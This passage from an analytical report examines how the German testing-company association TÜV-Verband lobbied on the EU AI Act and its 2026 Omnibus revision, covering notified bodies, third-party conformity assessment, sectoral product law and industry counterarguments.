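Parliament and the Council both planned to treat AI in a product as high-risk only if the product already needed third-party assessment. The association thought this was too narrow, because adding AI can create risks that the older product law did not anticipate. It wanted the Act to require a reassessment of the risks covered by each product law on the list. Kröhnert gave toys and smart home devices as examples. Most of them don't need third-party assessment, so the AI in them would not have to meet the strict requirements for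 high-risk AI.

The Act kept the narrow rule, and lawmakers narrowed it further in 2026. Under the adopted Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, AI that serves only convenience, automation or performance is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The rule also no longer covers products that need an outside test only because of radio interference, which may include some smart home devices.

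Parliament wanted to let providers of software for uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment or credit scoring, notify an authority that their system was not high-risk. The authority would have had three months to respond. The association rejected this opt-out, fearing that providers would use it to evade the rules and that authorities could not keep up. It preferred that the Commission specify the critical uses.

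Lawmakers gave providers more freedom than the version the association had criticized would have. Under the 2024 Act, a provider that considers its system not high-risk must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database, but it does not have to wait for an authority to respond before selling the system.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to end the registration as well, and the association objected that month. The BDI, the industry federation to which the association belongs, welcomed the proposal in its paper on the Omnibus (Khubbeeva and Pühl, 2026). Parliament and the Council kept the registration but cut two items from the form. One was the provider's short summary of why the system is not high-risk, though authorities can still ask for the full assessment.

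The association wanted to require a certificate from a notified body for every high-risk system in Annex III. It argued that only an independent check could rule out conflicts of interest, and that EU product law already relied on such checks for high-risk products. The demand succeeded only for some biometric systems, and the Omnibus did not change that.

Several smaller recommendations had mixed results.

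| Recommendation of July 2023 | Adopted text |
|---|---|
| Notified bodies should have extensive access to source code, training data and validation data | Full access to data sets, as far as the task requires; access to the trained model only after other means have failed |
| Certificates should be valid for four years | Up to four years for Annex III uses, up to five for products |
| Success in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised testing scheme, should not count as proof of conformity | Sandbox reports can speed up an assessment but do not replace it |
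| Member states should eventually have to set up sandboxes | Compulsory, with a deadline of 2 August 2027 since the Omnibus |
| One quality management system should be enough for AI and product rules | Allowed |
| Providers should have to measure and record energy use | Not required for high-risk systems |

### Designating notified bodies

In 2023 the association asked for uniform designation rules across the EU and minimum qualifications for the public officials who audit notified bodies. Otherwise, a lenient authority could give the bodies in its own country an advantage.

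The TÜV-Verband was later concerned that testing bodies might have to be designated twice. A body that already tests medical devices, for example, has gone through one designation procedure and could face another for AI. In a project first registered in June 2024, the association asks for existing designations to be extended to AI, with "no double notification" (Lobbyregister). Its 2026 project on the Omnibus also aims for workable designation procedures.

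The Omnibus adopts most of this position. A testing body can submit one application and go through one assessment for both the AI Act and its product law, but only where the product law also provides for this combined procedure. A body that works under several product laws applies for AI only once.

An interim rule also allows bodies already designated under product laws to assess AI if the authorities have checked them against certain requirements of the Act. These bodies must apply for designation under the Act by 28 January 2028. The AI requirements for products take effect on 2 August 2028, so an authority that receives an application on the last day would have about six months to process it before manufacturers need the certificates.

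This outcome is close to what the association wanted, but there is little reason to credit its lobbying. The Commission had included the single application in its own proposal. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, the Council supported it and Parliament deleted it, so the final text follows the Council. The BDI, which represents the companies that pay for testing, also welcomed it.

Khubbeeva and Pühl of the BDI went further and asked lawmakers to make the single application available regardless of what the product law provides. They also opposed a new set of codes that specify which kinds of AI a body may test, such as systems that process structured data. Lawmakers kept the codes and still made the single application depend on the product law.

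The TÜV-Verband also raised Germany's lack of supervisory staff and structures. In *KI-MIG*, a July 2026 press release on the German law implementing the AI Act, it welcomed the plan to concentrate AI market surveillance at the Federal Network Agency and called for the agency's capacity to grow quickly.

### The dispute over sectoral law

Testing companies and manufacturers came into sharper conflict during the Omnibus negotiations. The AI Act's requirements apply directly to products in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices and toys. For the cars and aircraft in Section B, lawmakers must first write equivalent requirements into the product laws.

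The BDI wanted to merge the sections and apply the looser Section B approach to all the products. Khubbeeva and Pühl argued that the AI standards were late, that manufacturers could not tell how they would fit with existing product standards, and that notified bodies were already at capacity. DIGITALEUROPE (2025), a federation of technology companies, had made the same case in June 2025. The BDI's paper makes it in almost the same words, so the two papers are not independent assessments of the problem. Siemens sought an exemption for industrial AI.

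The TÜV-Verband opposed the merger. On 11 March 2026 it published an open letter, *Keine Fragmentierung der EU KI-Regulierung* (2026), with eight other organisations, including the testing company DEKRA, TÜV AI.Lab and civil society groups such as AlgorithmWatch and the Open Knowledge Foundation. The letter argued that lawmakers would have to develop AI requirements again in many separate laws, with no guarantee of when or whether they would finish, and that differing standards and test procedures would mean more bureaucracy for companies. It also pointed out that the laws on toys, radio equipment and pressure equipment contain no specific AI requirements.

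According to the consultancy Kloepfel Consulting, the association also worried that companies might put less work into the committees that write common AI standards.

The letter argues about where the rules should be and does not call for more third-party assessment. AlgorithmWatch's signature is therefore evidence that the group supports a single AI law, but gives little indication of whether it would want a notified body to assess every recruitment tool.

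Disagreement over these products delayed a deal that negotiators had expected in late April 2026. They eventually moved only machinery to Section B, leaving medical devices, toys, lifts and the other products in Section A. The Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028, with a level of protection consistent with the AI Act.

The transfer of machinery will not necessarily reduce testing companies' work, because the Machinery Regulation itself requires a notified body where machine learning performs a safety function and the system's behaviour can change over time. The outcome is less certain for the products that were not transferred. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where a product law already gives equal or better protection, and it can then limit the corresponding AI Act requirements. This could give the BDI part of what it lost in the negotiations,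 although the Commission may not lower the overall level of protection.

Siemens did not get a general exemption. Manufacturers of industrial AI still benefit from the move of machinery and from the narrower definition of a safety component, since much factory software is meant to improve performance or check quality.

The BDI's Khubbeeva and Pühl also wanted no exceptions to the option in Article 43(3) that lets some manufacturers use internal control instead of a notified body if they apply harmonised standards. Lawmakers largely agreed. A manufacturer keeps any choice its product law offers and need not hire a notified body merely because the product contains high-risk AI. But manufacturers can't use the option until there are standards or common specifications for the AI requirements, so slow work on standards could bring notified bodies temporary business.

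Manufacturers also got more time. The BDI had asked for 24 more months for all high-risk requirements, but lawmakers granted 16 months for Annex III uses and 12 for products.

The argument over medical devices has continued since the Omnibus, because the EU is also revising its medical device rules. The TÜV-Verband's *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), a press release for a meeting of health ministers in September, warns against using that revision to take the devices out of the AI Act. The TÜV-Verband also criticised the position of the EU's health committee, saying that exemptions from the Act and fewer independent tests could create new risks for patients. Medical devices may matter more to the TÜV companies than machinery did, since medical software is one of the main fields in which the Act requires a notified body.

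### Allies among the testing companies

The association's obvious ally in Brussels is the TIC Council, whose members include the association itself and two of the TÜV companies. No TIC Council position paper on AI has turned up, so its position cannot be compared point by point with the association's demands. The federation did not sign the March 2026 letter, and no joint statement on AI by the two organisations has turned up. It is unknown whether any TÜV executives hold office in the federation.

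The link to DEKRA is much better documented. DEKRA competes with the TÜV companies and is not a member of their association. Its project on the Omnibus in the German Lobbyregister has the same title as the association's and a nearly identical description of its aims (Lobbyregister). Both organisations want clear rules on testing general-purpose AI, on sandboxes and on documentation, and insist that simplification must not weaken safety, consumer protection or fundamental rights. DEKRA also reported sending a two-page statement, almost certainly the open letter, on 11 March 2026 to the same ministries and members of the Bundestag as the association.

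The dates suggest that the text began with the association, which registered its project in the Lobbyregister on 16 February. TÜV Rheinland registered a copy on 18 June that still names the association. DEKRA registered its version on 29 June and replaced the association's name with its own. The three entries are good evidence of coordination, or at least of copying, so they should not count as three separate analyses of the law.

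Two other testing companies published their own papers. TÜV Austria, an extraordinary member of the association, shared the association's dislike of opt-outs and warned that they could lead to unequal treatment of similar products (TÜV AUSTRIA, 2023). It also complained that real guarantees of how an AI system performs had been abandoned in the draft Act and by the standards committees. The association's 2023 recommendations do not discuss this issue.

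BSI (2026), a British testing and standards group, devoted sections of its Omnibus paper to the single application, the role of notified bodies in assessing general-purpose AI, and the integrity of Annex I. The TÜV-Verband was concerned with the same subjects, which suggests that they mattered to the whole industry and not only to the German companies.

### Testing general-purpose models

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, became a second possible market. In 2023 Parliament proposed that developers assess these models themselves, arguing that notified bodies lacked the expertise. The TÜV-Verband replied that nobody, including the developers, had complete tools for testing such models yet, because the legal requirements and standards did not exist. It thereby conceded that the notified bodies weren't ready either. It wanted them to check any models that lawmakers considered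 highly critical, after a transition period in which testers and standards bodies could prepare.

Lawmakers did not require notified bodies to test the models, but since the Omnibus, notified bodies have had a guaranteed role in assessing some systems built on them. The Commission's AI Office supervises certain systems whose developer, or another company in the same group, also made the underlying model. It also supervises AI that is part of a very large online platform or search engine. If such a system is high-risk and needs third-party assessment, the Commission must give the work to a notified body, which the provider pays directly. Few systems are likely to qualify, since most Annex III uses need no third-party assessment.

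In September 2026, the TÜV-Verband called for independent bodies to test powerful AI models before their release. Its white paper *Frontier-KI sicher gestalten*, written with TÜV AI.Lab, also calls for a binding international safety framework.

### Are the testing companies creating their own demand?

Critics can charge that testing companies lobby for laws that force others to buy their services, and they can cite several proposals in the association's papers. Compulsory certificates for all of Annex III would bring in new customers, and expiring certificates would make those customers return. Tests of AI models before release would open another market. The title of the association's Omnibus project openly describes the evaluation as being in the interests of the testing bodies (Lobbyregister).

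Some of its requests fit the charge less well. A single quality management system for AI and product rules reduces auditing, and recording energy use brings testers little business. These were minor requests, though, and the association's most ambitious demands all involved more paid testing.

The TÜV-Verband argues that a company should not be the only judge of its own risky product. Its members have a commercial motive for saying so, but others with no tests to sell have made similar arguments. The German consumer federation vzbv wanted external assessment to be compulsory in some cases and available to any provider that asked for it. Jacobs, Kuch and Deu found in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* that relying on existing product laws leads to a risk classification that neglects the risks specific to AI. This supports the association's 2023 criticism of how the Act classifies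 products. But the three researchers also doubted whether several of the existing assessment procedures that testing companies sell suit AI at all.

The provider usually chooses and pays the notified body, so a body that wants repeat business has some reason to be accommodating. This weakens the association's claim that only independent testing could exclude conflicts of interest. Strict designation rules, which the association supported, reduce this risk but do not remove it. The association's 2023 recommendations also included no data on whether notified bodies catch faults that providers miss.

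TÜV Austria warned in *The EU AI Act is in force* (2024) that certificates based only on "paper audits" were unsuitable for high-risk AI and that testers should also examine how the system performs. If that is right, the value of a third-party assessment depends heavily on what the assessor examines.

Manufacturers object that the Act is already expensive. The *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus*, published by ERT, a forum of large European companies, cites a Commission estimate that a small or medium-sized company with a high-risk system would face initial costs of up to 319,000 euros, plus up to 150,000 euros a year. It also cites other studies that put the initial cost at 600,000 euros, including certification and staff, and estimate that this would cut such companies' profits by 30% to 40%.

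These figures are weak evidence against third-party assessment in particular, because a company that uses internal control has to meet the same requirements. The estimates of 319,000 and 600,000 euros come from different studies, and the higher one also includes staff, so the difference between them is not the price of a certificate. TÜV Austria says its audits take an acceptable amount of time and money even for complex models, but gives no prices in its statement.

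The association accepted that costs were a problem for small companies and start-ups, and in 2023 it suggested public funding, which would leave testers' fees intact. The vzbv wanted small providers to pay lower fees. Article 62 of the Act provides for lower fees by requiring charges for conformity assessment to reflect a small provider's size.

Industry also argues that there are too few notified bodies to do the work. One problem is the slow designation of bodies for AI, which the European Parliament's research service also lists as a bottleneck (EPRS, 2026). Quicker procedures can help, and the TÜV-Verband lobbied for them.

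The other is a lack of experienced testers, which a quicker procedure does not fix. DIGITALEUROPE said notified bodies for medical devices were already under strain. The BDI said the same of bodies for cars and machinery, but gave no waiting times or staff numbers. Cars are also a poor example, because AI in them was never subject to the Act's own conformity assessment.

If the shortage is real, it is a serious objection to the association's 2023 demand for certificates for all of Annex III. That would have added recruitment, education, credit and many other uses to the testers' workload, and the association did not estimate how many testers would be needed. The shortage is a weaker objection to third-party assessment of products that already need it, since their manufacturers have to deal with a notified body anyway.
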